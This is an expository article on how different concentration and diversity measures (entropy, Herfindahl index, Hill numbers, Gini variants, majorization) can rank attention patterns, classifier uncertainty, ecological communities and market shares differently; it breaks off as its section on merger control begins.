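# How the choice of concentration measure affects findings about attention, feature sparsity and uncertainty monitors

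## What concentration measures are and when they must agree

A concentration measure is a number that expresses how far a total is held by a few items rather than spread across many. Economists apply such measures to incomes and market shares, and ecologists to species abundances. Neural network researchers apply them to attention weights, the activity of a model's internal features and the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. There are many concentration measures, and they rank some pairs of distributions in opposite orders.

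Attention supplies a simple case. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inside a transformer, the network design behind most language models, each attention head distributes a weight of one over the tokens within its reach. Suppose that one head puts 0.6 of its weight on a single token and 0.1 on each of four others, while another head puts one third on each of three tokens:

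A = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)

B = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

Whether pattern A or pattern B is sharper depends on what "sharper" means, and the common measures define it differently. A has the higher peak but spreads 40 per cent of its weight over four other tokens. B divides its weight evenly among three tokens and puts none elsewhere.

### The measures and their formulas

All the measures start from shares. The share pᵢ of item i is its amount divided by the total, so shares are never negative and add up to one. Attention weights and probabilities are already shares.

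Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where an item with a share of zero contributes nothing. Entropy is 0 when one item has everything and ln n when n items have equal shares, so a higher value means a more even spread. It comes to 1.23 for A and 1.10 for B. (Logarithms to base 2 would multiply both values by the same constant.)

The Herfindahl index, which ecologists call Simpson concentration, is the sum of squared shares:

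Σ pᵢ²

It is also the probability that two random draws with replacement pick the same item. A higher value means more concentration. A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.33.

The top-k share is simpler still. It is the fraction of the total in the k largest items, and the analyst has to choose k.

Entropy and the Herfindahl index run in opposite directions and in different units, which makes them awkward to compare. Hill numbers put them on one scale. The Hill number of order q is

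N(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

and its unit is a number of items. Ricotta and Feoli (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere. Does it make ecological sense?*, explain the idea for species: a community's effective number is the number of equally abundant species that would give the same diversity value. The order q sets how much the large shares count. At order 0 the formula just counts the items with a non-zero share. At order 2 it gives one divided by the Herfindahl index. At order 1 the formula breaks down, but its limit is the exponential of Shannon entropy. As q grows without bound, only the largest share matters, and the Hill number tends to one divided by that share.

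The Rényi entropy of order q is the logarithm of the Hill number of the same order, that is, ln(Σ pᵢ^q)/(1−q). *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), a machine-learning paper on diversity metrics, cites Tom Leinster's proof that Hill numbers are the only metrics that satisfy a set of axioms ecologists have proposed, provided one treats all species as completely dissimilar. The paper counts this condition among the shortcomings of Hill numbers.

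The Gini coefficient comes from the study of incomes and measures inequality among a fixed list of n items. It averages the differences between all pairs of shares:

G = (1/2n) Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ|

It is 0 when all n shares are equal and reaches 1 − 1/n when one item has everything.

For the two attention patterns the measures divide as follows.

| Measure | A | B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
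| Number of non-zero shares, N(0) | 5 | 3 | B |
| Shannon entropy | 1.23 | 1.10 | B |
| Effective number of order 1 | 3.41 | 3 | B |
| Herfindahl index | 0.40 | 0.33 | A |
| Effective number of order 2 | 2.5 | 3 | A |
| Largest share | 0.60 | 0.33 | A |
| Top-2 share | 0.70 | 0.67 | A |
| Top-3 share | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
| Gini coefficient over five positions | 0.40 | 0.40 | tie |

Entropy and the Herfindahl index disagree because they weight A's four small tokens differently. The leading token contributes 0.31 of A's entropy of 1.23, about a quarter, and the small tokens contribute the rest. But the leading token contributes 0.36 of A's sum of squares of 0.40, or nine tenths, because squaring reduces each small token's share from 0.1 to 0.01. Ricotta and Feoli draw the same contrast for species, with the Simpson index responding mainly to common species and Shannon entropy being more sensitive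 to rare ones.

A plot of the Hill number against its order, which ecologists call a diversity profile, shows the whole disagreement. Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that the profile is continuous and never rises as the order increases. B's profile is flat at 3, since equal shares give the same effective number at every order. A's profile starts at 5, passes 3.41 at order 1 and 2.5 at order 2, and falls towards 1.67. The two profiles cross once, near order 1.35, so B is the sharper pattern at lower orders and A at higher ones. Nothing about attention favors 1.35 or the orders on either side of it. The choice between Shannon entropy (order 1) and the Herfindahl index (order 2) therefore determines which pattern counts as sharper, though researchers usually don't intend it to.

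### Which measures are the same measure in another scale

Several of these measures are functions of one another, so they always agree on which of two distributions is more concentrated. Shannon entropy and the Hill number of order 1 form one group. The Herfindahl index, the Hill number of order 2 and the Rényi entropy of order 2 form another. The largest share and the Hill number of infinite order form a third. Replacing one measure with another from the same group does not test whether a finding depends on the choice of measure.

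The scale can still matter for other reasons, and ecologists disagree about which is best. Hill numbers have a doubling property, meaning that if two equally large communities with no species in common each have diversity D, the pooled community has diversity 2D. Ricotta and Feoli argue that this property isn't desirable in every application. They point out that a new species often matters more to a community of five species than to one of five hundred, and think a measure should then reflect the difference, as entropy does. For equally common species, entropy rises by 0.18 when a sixth joins five and by 0.002 when one more joins five hundred, while the Hill number rises by one in both cases.

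That dispute does not affect how two single distributions rank, but it does affect averages, and studies of neural networks routinely average over inputs, positions or heads. Suppose one head attends to a single token on half of its inputs and evenly to nine tokens on the other half, while another always attends evenly to four. The variable head looks more diffuse by mean effective number, which is 5 compared with 4 for the steady head, but less diffuse by mean entropy, which is 1.10 compared with 1.39. Both calculations use order 1, so the reversal comes entirely from taking the logarithm before averaging instead of after.

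### Two quantities called Gini

The name "Gini" belongs to two different measures, and confusing them changes results. One is the Gini coefficient defined above. The other is Gini impurity,

1 − Σ pᵢ²

which is familiar from decision trees, where learning algorithms use it to choose how to split the data. Machine-learning papers often write plain "Gini" or "Gini index" for it. Ecologists use the same formula and call it Simpson diversity or, as in *Functional zoning of biodiversity profiles* (2023), the Gini-Simpson index. Gini impurity is one minus the Herfindahl index, so it ranks distributions exactly as the Herfindahl index and the Hill number of order 2 do. The Gini coefficient belongs to no order of the Hill family.

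The two also point in opposite directions. A high Gini coefficient means concentration, whereas a high Gini impurity means spread. A and B have impurities of 0.60 and 0.67, which makes A the more concentrated, but their coefficients tie at 0.40. If B is changed slightly to (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), the two measures disagree. B's Gini coefficient over five positions rises to 0.42, which makes it more concentrated than A, but its impurity of 0.665 is still higher than A's, which makes it less concentrated. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "Gini" alone which result a paper has found, but they can tell from the formula, which uses squared shares for the impurity and differences between pairs (or a sorted list) for the coefficient.

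The coefficient also depends on which positions are listed. B's value of 0.40 assumes five positions, two of them empty. Over its three nonempty positions, B is equal and its coefficient is 0. Over ten positions, A and B both have a coefficient of 0.70. Empty positions do not affect entropy, the Herfindahl index or Hill numbers of positive order, and the Hill number of order 0 counts only nonempty positions. Economists would call this a difference between relative and absolute concentration. For an attention head, the natural list is every token the head could have attended to, so the coefficient should include empty positions, but a comparison between heads is sound only if both use the same list.

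A and padded B tie exactly because the Gini coefficient depends only on the sum of all the top-k shares. If T is that sum from k = 1 to k = n, then G = (2T − 1)/n − 1. The top-k shares are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for A, and 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1 and 1 for padded B, so T is 4.0 for both. A's larger shares at k = 1 and 2 offset B's larger shares at k = 3 and 4.

### The majorization theorem

Concentration measures cannot disagree about which of two distributions is more concentrated when one *majorizes* the other, meaning that its top-k share is at least as large for every k. If the distributions have different lengths, we pad the shorter one with zeros. In the two lists of top-k shares above, neither distribution majorizes the other, because A has the larger top-1 share and B has the larger top-3 share.

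The idea goes back to a 1929 paper by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya and to their 1934 book *Inequalities*. According to *Majorization* (Arnold, 2007), researchers in many fields later reinvented it under other names, and it became widely known only after Marshall and Olkin published a book on it in 1979. Economists use it when they compare Lorenz curves. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income that the poorest x per cent of people receive. Top-k shares contain the same information but start from the largest values instead of the smallest.

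The central theorem links top-k shares to transfers that move part of a larger share to a smaller one, but no more than the gap between them. It states that y majorizes x if and only if a finite chain of such transfers turns y into x. In economics, the Pigou-Dalton principle requires that such a transfer never raise measured inequality, and this is also one of six criteria proposed for measures of sparsity.

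Bruno and Vaccaro (2024), in *A Note on Equivalent Conditions for Majorization*, show how to build a chain of this kind. Sort both lists from largest to smallest. Find the last position j at which y has more than x, and then the first later position k at which x has more than y. Majorization ensures that there is one. At these positions

yⱼ > xⱼ ≥ xₖ > yₖ

so position j in y holds more than position k. Now move the smaller of the two gaps, yⱼ − xⱼ or xₖ − yₖ, from j to k. The move goes from a larger share to a smaller one, it cannot overshoot, and afterwards at least one more position matches x. The new list still majorizes x, so the procedure can start again. Because the last transfer settles two positions at once, a list of n items never needs more than n − 1 transfers.

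Their worked example turns the list (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) into (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) in two transfers. The first transfer moves 0.1 from the first position to the second, which gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). The second moves 0.2 from the first position to the third, which gives the final list. Across the three lists, the Herfindahl index falls from 0.42 to 0.36 to 0.28, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.35 to 0.15, and entropy rises from 1.09 to 1.17 to 1.31.

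The measures in that example had to agree. If a transfer never increases concentration under a given measure, a chain of transfers doesn't either. So whenever y majorizes x, y is at least as concentrated as x under every measure that obeys the transfer principle. Mathematicians call such measures Schur-convex if they rise with concentration and Schur-concave if they fall.

The usual measures qualify. Moving an amount d from a share a to a smaller share b changes the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares, by −2d(a − b − d), which is never positive as long as d does not exceed the gap a − b. Such a transfer also cannot raise any other measure that sums a convex function of the shares, such as negative entropy, the sum of p ln p. *Geometry of Rényi Entropy on the Majorization Lattice* (Yadav and Shkel, 2026) states the corresponding result for Rényi entropies of every order from zero upwards.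 The Gini coefficient qualifies because transfers cannot raise any top-k share, and the coefficient rises with the sum of those shares.

Conversely, if neither distribution majorizes the other, some pair of measures disagrees. Such a pair is easy to find because each top-k share is itself a measure that obeys the transfer principle. For example, k = 1 ranks A as more concentrated, while k = 3 ranks B as more concentrated. *Majorisation as a Theory for Uncertainty* (Volodina, Sonenberg and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding result for entropy-like measures: if every sum of a convex function of the shares ranks two distributions the same way, then one majorizes the other.

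Atkinson (1970) applied this reasoning to incomes in *On the measurement of inequality*, treating the measurement of inequality as formally the same problem as the measurement of risk. Two income distributions with the same mean can be ranked independently of the choice of utility function if and only if their Lorenz curves do not cross. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on a value judgement about whose income matters more, and Atkinson argued that the analyst should make that judgement explicit by specifying a social welfare function.

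The choice of measure can change a physical prediction. *Majorization requires infinitely many second laws* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2022) describes a box with three compartments, with half of the gas molecules in the first and half in the second. A rule based on entropy alone would allow the gas, once the walls are removed, to move by itself to a state with two thirds of the molecules in the first compartment and one sixth in each of the others, because entropy would rise from 0.69 to 0.87. Diffusion cannot produce this change, since molecules would have to crowd into a compartment that already holds half of them. Majorization correctly rules it out, because neither state majorizes the other. The Herfindahl index and the Gini coefficient do not distinguish the two states, since the Herfindahl index is 0.50 for both and the Gini coefficient is 0.33 for both.

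### When the condition holds and how often it fails

Some changes guarantee majorization, so the choice of measure cannot reverse the direction of a finding about them. One such change is merging items. Yadav and Shkel note that adding together some of a distribution's shares produces a distribution that majorizes the original. For instance, merging two of A's minor tokens gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), which is more concentrated than A on any measure that obeys the transfer principle and is unaffected by adding empty positions.

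Majorization can also compare methods for rounding vote shares to whole seats, as in a theorem by Marshall, Olkin and Pukelsheim that Arnold reports. John Quincy Adams proposed rounding up, which favours small parties, and Thomas Jefferson proposed rounding down, which favours large ones. The seat allocation under Jefferson's rule always majorizes the one under Adams's, and moving single seats from parties with fewer votes to parties with more can turn Adams's allocation into Jefferson's.

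For attention, the most useful case is a change of temperature, which multiplies all of a head's raw scores by a constant. The softmax function makes each attention weight proportional to the exponential of its score, so multiplying the scores by a constant greater than one raises every weight to that power and rescales the results to add up to one. This increases larger weights relative to smaller ones, so no top-k share can fall. For example, doubling the scores behind A turns it into (0.9, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025). If training only scaled up a head's scores, every measure would show a sharper head on every input. The measures can disagree only if the distribution also changes shape, such as by gaining a new peak and a longer tail.

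Schwartz and Winship's *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality* examined Simon Kuznets's data on individual incomes in twelve countries around 1950. The Lorenz curves crossed for 50 of the 66 pairs of countries, including the United States and India. So in about three quarters of the comparisons, the theorem did not guarantee that the measures would agree.

When two curves cross, two given measures may rank the pair differently, but they don't have to. In the same data, the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation (CV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) ranked only ten of the 66 pairs differently. Both measures obey the transfer principle, so all ten must be among the 50 pairs whose curves cross, or one in five of those pairs. For a fixed number n of people, the Herfindahl index equals (1 + CV²)/n, so this is close to a comparison of the Gini coefficient with the Herfindahl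 index.

The standard deviation of the logarithm of income did much worse, disagreeing with the coefficient of variation on 28 pairs. India ranked eleventh of the twelve countries and Sweden fourth by the Gini coefficient, but India ranked third and Sweden eleventh by the standard deviation of logarithms. This measure can rise when money passes from a very rich person to a slightly less rich one. It therefore breaks the transfer principle and can disagree with the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation even when one distribution majorizes the other. These rates do not carry over to neural networks, where the distributions have quite different shapes, but they show that crossing can be the normal case in real data.

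When neither of two distributions majorizes the other, majorization does not rank them. Volodina and colleagues regard this as a merit because, in their view, one must first specify in what way a distribution is to be more uncertain before asking which one is. Schwartz and Winship argue that a criterion that settles 24 per cent of cases is not enough to work with, so the theory needs an addition, and they favour the measure that Atkinson derived from an explicit welfare function. Both groups want a reason for the choice of measure rather than a default. Attention and model uncertainty have no welfare function, so the reason would have to come from what the measure is used for.

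### Why several entropies are not a substitute

Agreement among several entropies is better evidence than a single entropy, but it does not establish majorization. Hack and colleagues considered sets of entropy-like measures in which each measure responds strictly to every concentrating change. They proved that, once the number of possible outcomes is large enough, no finite set of this kind can decide majorization. The n − 1 top-k shares do decide it, and the theorem does not cover them because each share is unchanged by some transfers. For example, A's top-1 share stays at 0.6 however the remaining 0.4 is divided among its four small tokens. Checking the top-k shares directly is conclusive and takes only one sort and one running sum for each distribution.

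Even the complete family of Hill numbers falls short. The standard example comes from quantum physics, in Jonathan and Plenio, in *Entanglement-assisted local manipulation of pure quantum states*. Two parties who share an entangled pair of particles may want to convert its state into another one, using only local operations and ordinary communication. A theorem by Michael Nielsen states that they can do so with certainty exactly when the target's list of shares majorizes the list they start from. (The shares here are the squared coefficients that describe the entanglement.) Jonathan and Plenio chose

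C = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1)

D = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0)

The largest share is 0.4 in C and 0.5 in D, but the top-2 share is 0.80 in C and 0.75 in D. So neither majorizes the other, and conversion can fail in either direction.

The physicists then let the two parties borrow another entangled pair, with shares (0.6, 0.4), which they must return unchanged. Each list now contains every product of an original share and a borrowed share. For C, these are 0.24, 0.24, 0.16, 0.16, 0.06, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.04. For D, they are 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0 and 0. The running sums for D are now at least as large as those for C at every step, so the parties can convert C to D. Jonathan and Plenio compared the borrowed pair to a catalyst, and physicists call the resulting relation catalytic majorization.

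The trick also applies to measurement, because Hill numbers multiply when one combines independent distributions in this way. The combined list for D majorizes the combined list for C, so C's combined Hill number is at least as large at every order. Dividing both by the Hill number of (0.6, 0.4) shows that C is at least as spread out as D at every order from zero to infinity. The effective numbers for C and D are 4 and 3 at order 0, 3.30 and 2.83 at order 1, 2.94 and 2.67 at order 2, and 2.5 and 2 at order infinity. The Gini coefficient agrees, at 0.30 for C and 0.375 for D. Yet the two largest items hold more of the total in C. If C and D were attention patterns, C would better support the claim that two tokens take most of the attention, even though it is more spread out by every Hill number.

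*Inequalities that Collectively Completely Characterize the Catalytic Majorization Relation* (Klimesh, 2007) shows that, apart from trivial exceptions, one distribution majorizes another with the help of a catalyst if and only if strict Rényi-type inequalities hold at every real order, including negative orders. Agreement at all orders therefore corresponds to catalytic majorization, which is weaker than ordinary majorization.

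The negative orders matter because they give great weight to the smallest shares, but few people compute them. *Entropy and Diversity* explains that Hill numbers of negative order do not reach their maximum at the even distribution, which disqualifies them as measures of diversity. Leaving them out makes agreement even easier to obtain. For example, the lists (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.41, 0.09) tie at order 0, and the first is more concentrated at every positive order. At order 1, their effective numbers are 1.89 and 2.53. But the first list's top-2 share is 0.90, and the second's is 0.91. No catalyst can remove this disagreement, because Jonathan and Plenio proved that the smallest share of the more concentrated list must be no larger than that of the other list, and here the smallest shares are 0.1 and 0.09.

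### Three outcomes and two

With three items, two lists of shares are not comparable, and measures can disagree about them, exactly when one list has both the larger maximum and the larger minimum. Jonathan and Plenio give the example of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). At order 1 the effective numbers are 2.59 and 2.57, so by entropy the first list is slightly more spread out. At order 2 they are 2.27 and 2.38, and the ranking reverses. Two standard measures can therefore disagree about which of a classifier's answers is less certain even when it has only three classes.

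With two outcomes this cannot happen. If the larger share is a, the other is 1 − a, so a is the only top-k share that can vary. The distribution with the larger a majorizes the other. Any two distributions over two outcomes are therefore comparable, as Jonathan and Plenio observe, and Hack and colleagues do too. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), entropy is 0.33 and 0.61, the Herfindahl index is 0.82 and 0.58, and the Gini coefficient is 0.4 and 0.2. All three measures rank (0.9, 0.1) as more concentrated. If a yes-or-no classifier passes its least certain answers to a human reviewer, ranking those answers by entropy, Gini impurity or the larger probability gives the same order.

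Even when entropy and Gini impurity must agree on which of two classifiers is more certain on any single input, their averages over many inputs can disagree. Suppose that one two-class classifier is completely certain on half of its inputs and splits its probability evenly on the other half, while another always gives 0.87 to its preferred answer. The first is more certain overall by mean entropy (0.35 versus 0.39) but less certain by mean Gini impurity (0.25 versus 0.23).

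## Species counts in ecology

Biological communities usually contain far more than two species, so measures of their diversity may disagree. By 1970 ecologists had many indices of species diversity, the most popular of them borrowed from information theory. Hurlbert (1971), in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, proposed abandoning the term. He argued that authors had defined it in so many ways that it conveyed only "something to do with community structure". He also complained that nobody had explained what a number of bits per individual means for the organisms.

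Hurlbert used two invented communities of 100,000 individuals each to illustrate how diversity indices can conflict. One has six species of nearly equal size. The other has a dominant species with 40,000 individuals and 90 rare species with 667 each. Shannon entropy and the Hill number of order 2 both rank the 91-species community as more diverse. Hurlbert's table shows the indices disagreeing because it gives that community's Hill number as 5.00, below the six-species community's 5.98, but the correct value from the abundances is 6.10.

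His point holds if the dominant species is slightly more abundant. If it makes up 45 per cent of the community and the 90 others share the rest equally, the effective number at order 1 is 23.6 for the 91-species community and 5.99 for the six-species one. At order 2 the ranking reverses, with 4.86 for the 91-species community and 5.98 for the six-species one.

Hurlbert doubted that anyone would find an objective way to weigh the number of species against the evenness of their abundances. He recommended quantities with a direct biological meaning instead. One is the probability that two individuals who meet at random belong to different species, which is Gini impurity with a small correction for the finite number of individuals. He expected an insect that feeds on a single plant species to need sharper senses to find that plant when this probability is high.

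### From single indices to profiles

Mark Hill proposed another solution in 1973, building on the entropies Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* explains Hill's family of diversity measures as a choice of average. If a species has share pᵢ, its rarity is 1/pᵢ, and a community is diverse if the average individual belongs to a rare species. The arithmetic mean of rarity over individuals is the number of species (order 0), the geometric mean is the exponential of Shannon entropy (order 1), and the harmonic mean is one divided by the Herfindahl index (order 2). The dispute among ecologists over these three indices was therefore, in effect, about which mean to use.

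G. P. Patil and C. Taillie asked which communities can be ranked at all. Pisces Conservation's *Diversity ordering*, a page of software documentation, cites their 1979 work for the view that summarising species number and relative abundance in one figure inevitably produces inconsistent rankings. Ecologists call two communities non-comparable when no consistent ranking exists. Pisces Conservation's *Right-tailed Sum Diversity Ordering* describes one of Patil and Taillie's tests, which leaves out the i most abundant species and plots the remaining share of total abundance against i. This remainder is one minus the top-i share, so the test is majorization in another form.

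In 1995 Béla Tóthmérész surveyed twelve methods of ordering communities, according to *Multidimensional indices and orders of diversity*. Plotting Hill numbers against their order makes it easier to see where the curves for different communities cross than some other plots do. Patil and Taillie plotted entropies, which carry the same information, but Patil noted that crossings are often hard to see on such a plot.

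### Field surveys with conflicting verdicts

Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, drew profiles for several published surveys, including one of the corals on a reef off Roatán, in the western Caribbean, from 1996 to 2005. Observers recorded three fewer species in 2005 than in 1996, so diversity fell by species count. But the profiles for the two years cross near order 0.3, and the 2005 community has two to three more effective species at every order from 1 upwards. Entropy and the Herfindahl index would both have shown a gain in diversity, because the abundances of the remaining species had become more even.

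For butterflies of the subfamily Nymphalinae in the Ecuadorian rainforest, the diversity profiles of the understorey and canopy cross near order 3.1. The understorey is more diverse by all three standard indices (species count, entropy and the Herfindahl index). The canopy is slightly more diverse only by measures that depend almost entirely on the most common species, so an ecologist who checked just the standard indices would miss the crossing.

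Such conflicts are common. Leinster and Cobbold compared 16 sites from a survey of seabed animals on the Norwegian continental shelf and found that the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs, or 44 per cent. There may be more crossings, because the published table gave Hill numbers only at orders 0, 1 and 2, and a pair like the Nymphalinae would not show up there. In principle two profiles can cross any number of times, though field data rarely produce more than one crossing. The diets of flounders at three sites in an Irish estuary are an exception, with one pair of profiles crossing twice, by very small margins. The ranking of the three sites changes several times as the order rises.

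### The replication principle

The replication principle requires every diversity measure to double when two equal communities with no shared species are pooled. Hill numbers of every order satisfy this requirement. If the two communities have the same list of shares, pooling them halves every share and doubles the number of entries. This multiplies the sum Σ pᵢ^q by 2 × 2^(−q), or 2^(1−q), and the exponent 1/(1−q) in the Hill formula turns that factor into 2. Entropy instead rises by ln 2, about 0.69, whatever its value before pooling.

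Measuring diversity by entropy, which is the logarithm of the effective number, does not change any ranking, but it distorts percentages. *Entropy and Diversity* adapts an example from the ecologist Lou Jost, in which an oil company plans work that will destroy all wildlife on 8 of 16 equal islands. Each island has an effective number of 4 species and shares no species with the others, so the effective number for the whole group would fall by half, from 64 to 32. If diversity is measured by entropy, the company's lawyers can say that the work preserves 83 per cent of it, because ln 32 is 83 per cent of ln 64. The environmentalists' lawyers can say that the work destroys 83 per cent, because the eight islands that would lose their wildlife also have an entropy of ln 32.

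Jost's article *Entropy and diversity* (2006) made the general case for effective numbers. Jost thought Hurlbert had blamed the concept of diversity for a fault in the indices. He argued that a diversity index is not itself a diversity, just as a sphere's radius is not its volume, and that engineers who used the radius in place of the volume would get dangerous results. D equally common species have a Gini impurity of 1 − 1/D, so an impurity of x converts to an effective number of 1/(1 − x).

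A popular measure of how similar two communities are divides the average diversity index of the separate communities by the index of the pooled one. Jost showed how converting the indices to effective numbers changes this ratio. Suppose Costa Rica and Indonesia each have 50 equally common bird species and share none. The ratio is 0.5 with species counts, 0.85 with entropy and 0.99 with Gini impurity. After conversion, it is 0.5 in all three cases, the lowest value possible for two equal communities.

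In a survey of 11,696 fruit-feeding butterflies in a South American rainforest, the average species was more than 30 times as common in its preferred layer, canopy or understorey, as in the other. Yet the two layers were 95 per cent similar when measured by Gini impurity. Converting the same index to an effective number of species reduced the similarity to 59 per cent, close to the minimum of 50. Both measures have order 2, so the difference is due only to their scale.

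Jost writes in *What do we mean by diversity?* that biologists now usually make this conversion. Ricotta and Feoli object that doubling isn't desirable in every application, which is still a reason not to treat it as a universal rule. The replication principle also doesn't determine which order to use, because all Hill numbers obey it. Jost prefers order 1 because it alone weighs species exactly by their frequency, without favouring rare or common ones. *Entropy and Diversity* treats the order as a viewpoint and holds that none is right or wrong.

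Geneticists have recently taken up the argument. Morrison (2026), in *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity*, showed that four measures of how many genetic variants contribute to a trait, which Luke O'Connor and Guy Sella proposed as different kinds of mean, are the Hill numbers of orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity. In one of her examples, a single variant accounts for 99 per cent of the variation and 9,999 others share the rest. The effective number of variants is 10,000 at order 0 but 1.16 at order 1. O'Connor and Sella approximated the measure of infinite order with a smoother formula, which Morrison found breaks the replication principle unless the contributions within each set are equal.

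### When species resemble one another

All the measures above treat any two species as completely different, so their results depend on how taxonomists divide organisms into species. For example, a community with shares (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) majorizes one with shares (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so no Hill number ranks the first as more diverse. If genetic evidence leads taxonomists to split the first community's most common species into two equal ones, its shares become (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1). The second community then majorizes the first, and every Hill number ranks the first as more diverse. The ranking changes at every order even though the animals are the same, so checking several orders would not reveal the problem.

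Leinster and Cobbold's remedy is to include similarity in the formula. The user supplies a number Zᵢⱼ for each pair of species, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The diversity of order q is then

(Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), where (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The quantity (Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between species i and an individual drawn at random, so it is high for species that are common or similar to common species. If different species have zero similarity, (Zp)ᵢ equals pᵢ and the formula gives the ordinary Hill number. At order 2, the formula gives one divided by the expected similarity of two random individuals.

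In the example, the split raises the ordinary Hill number of order 2 from 2.17 to 3.57, past the other community's 2.94. If the calculation accounts for similarity and the two new species are assigned a similarity of 0.9, the number rises only to 2.26 and the ranking does not change.

Leinster and Cobbold found the same effect in field counts of another butterfly subfamily, the Charaxinae, from the Ecuadorian survey. The canopy sample contains 196 butterflies of six species, and the understorey sample 82 butterflies of five. When all species are treated as distinct, the canopy is more diverse at every order up to about 5, and the two are almost level at higher orders. But 72 per cent of the canopy butterflies belong to three species of one genus, *Memphis*, compared with 41 per cent in the understorey. When Leinster and Cobbold treated species of the same genus as half alike, the understorey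 became more diverse at all orders above about 1. At order 2, including similarity lowers the canopy's diversity from 3.68 to 2.43 and the understorey's from 3.21 to 2.84.

The value of one half for similarity within a genus is arbitrary, but the reversal does not depend closely on it. At order 2, the understorey ranks as more diverse for any value above about 0.2. Leaving similarity out is also a choice of value, because it sets similarity to zero.

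Accounting for similarity between types can also remove a disagreement between diversity measures. Leinster and Cobbold compared gut microbes from a lean child and an overweight mother, using DNA sequences because only a fraction of microbial species have been classified. When every type is treated as distinct, the two diversity profiles cross near order 1, so which community ranks as more diverse depends on the order. When genetic similarity is included, the child's community is more diverse at every order.

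### Small samples and unseen species

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* points out that Hill numbers also require the prevalence of each species to be known. Field ecologists have only samples, which miss rare species. The resulting error depends strongly on the order. Missing a species lowers the count by one however rare it is, but it changes entropy less and hardly affects the sum of squared shares.

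The 91-species community with a 45 per cent dominant species shows how far apart the errors can be. The table gives what a random sample of 100 individuals would show on average. (For orders 1 and 2 it averages the entropy or the Herfindahl index over samples and then converts the result to an effective number.)

| Order | Whole community | Sample of 100 | Sample as percentage of whole |
|---|---|---|---|
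| 0 | 91 | 42 | 46 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 14.6 | 62 |
| 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 | 96 |

Comparing two samples of different sizes is therefore unsafe, above all at order 0. Hurlbert's answer was to reduce them to a common size n and compare the expected number of species in n individuals, a procedure that ecologists call rarefaction. When the community is large, this number is

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

But the ranking can depend on the n chosen, as Hurlbert warned. Two random individuals from his six-species community belong to 1.83 species on average, compared with 1.79 for the 91-species community. With ten individuals the order reverses, with averages of 5.0 and 6.3 species. Sample size acts much like the order of a Hill number. At n = 2, the expected number of species is one plus the probability that the two individuals belong to different species, so it ranks communities as the Herfindahl index does. As n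 grows, it approaches the full species count. The statistician Udny Yule had earlier found the same problem with authors' vocabularies, and cautioned that one author may use twice as many different words as another in samples of a given length without having twice the vocabulary.

Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of diversity*, had objected that the indices of his day were statistics of a sample instead of constants of the population, and that one of them, by R. A. Fisher, did not always give values independent of sample size. The sum of squared shares does not have this defect, because it has an exact unbiased estimator. If a random sample of n individuals contains nᵢ of species i, the estimator is

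Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of species i in the community, can be estimated by the fraction of pairs in the sample that belong to the same species. Every pair has probability Σ pᵢ² of matching, so the fraction equals Σ pᵢ² on average. In principle, the estimate needs only two individuals, and it doesn't require knowing the number of species in the community. For counts of 3, 1 and 1, the estimate is 6/20, or 0.30. Summing the squared sample shares would give 0.44, which is too high on average because it pairs each individual with itself.

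Neither entropy nor the species count has an unbiased estimator based on a fixed number n of random draws. The expected value of any quantity computed from n draws is a polynomial in the shares, and neither measure is a polynomial. Ecologists do have methods for estimating the number of unseen species, and researchers now also apply them to the sampled answers of language models.

The order-2 estimator is unbiased for the Herfindahl index but not for its reciprocal, the effective number. A small sample can still give an estimate far from the true value. The sample also has to be random, which Hurlbert considered rare in the field.

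Leinster and Cobbold assume a complete census in their profiles. The coral result from Roatán is therefore less secure at order 0 than at orders 1 and 2, because a few overlooked species could account for the apparent loss at order 0.

### What a profile settles

If one profile lies wholly above another, every Hill number of order 0 or above ranks the two communities the same way, though a top-k share may rank them differently. If the profiles cross, the position of the crossing shows whether the difference in ranking comes from rare species or dominant ones. Plotting the whole profile also makes it harder for a scientist to pick, knowingly or not, an index that supports a favoured conclusion. The profile loses no information about the shares, because two communities with the same profile must have the same shares, though possibly in a different order.

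Researchers cannot use the profile to determine which species to treat as alike. Leinster and Cobbold accept that this makes diversity subjective and think it should be, because one community can be genetically more diverse than another but functionally less diverse.

The choice of order also depends on the purpose. An ecologist concerned with extinctions has reason to read the profile near order 0, where a rare species counts as much as a common one. Order 2 is the natural choice for studying how often animals meet others of their own species, because it is defined by the probability of such meetings. At Roatán, the first approach would show a decline in diversity between 1996 and 2005, and the second an increase.

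## Market shares in merger control

Authorities that review company mergers measure how concentrated a market's sales are among a few firms. Companies need to know in advance whether a merger is likely to meet a legal challenge, which requires a single number and a threshold, so a full diversity profile would be of little use. For many years, US authorities used the four-firm share, the combined market share of the four largest firms. The Justice Department included it in its first merger guidelines, in 1968. According to Kwoka (1985), in *The Herfindahl Index in Theory and Practice*, it stayed in use because anyone could look it up in the Census of Manufactures.

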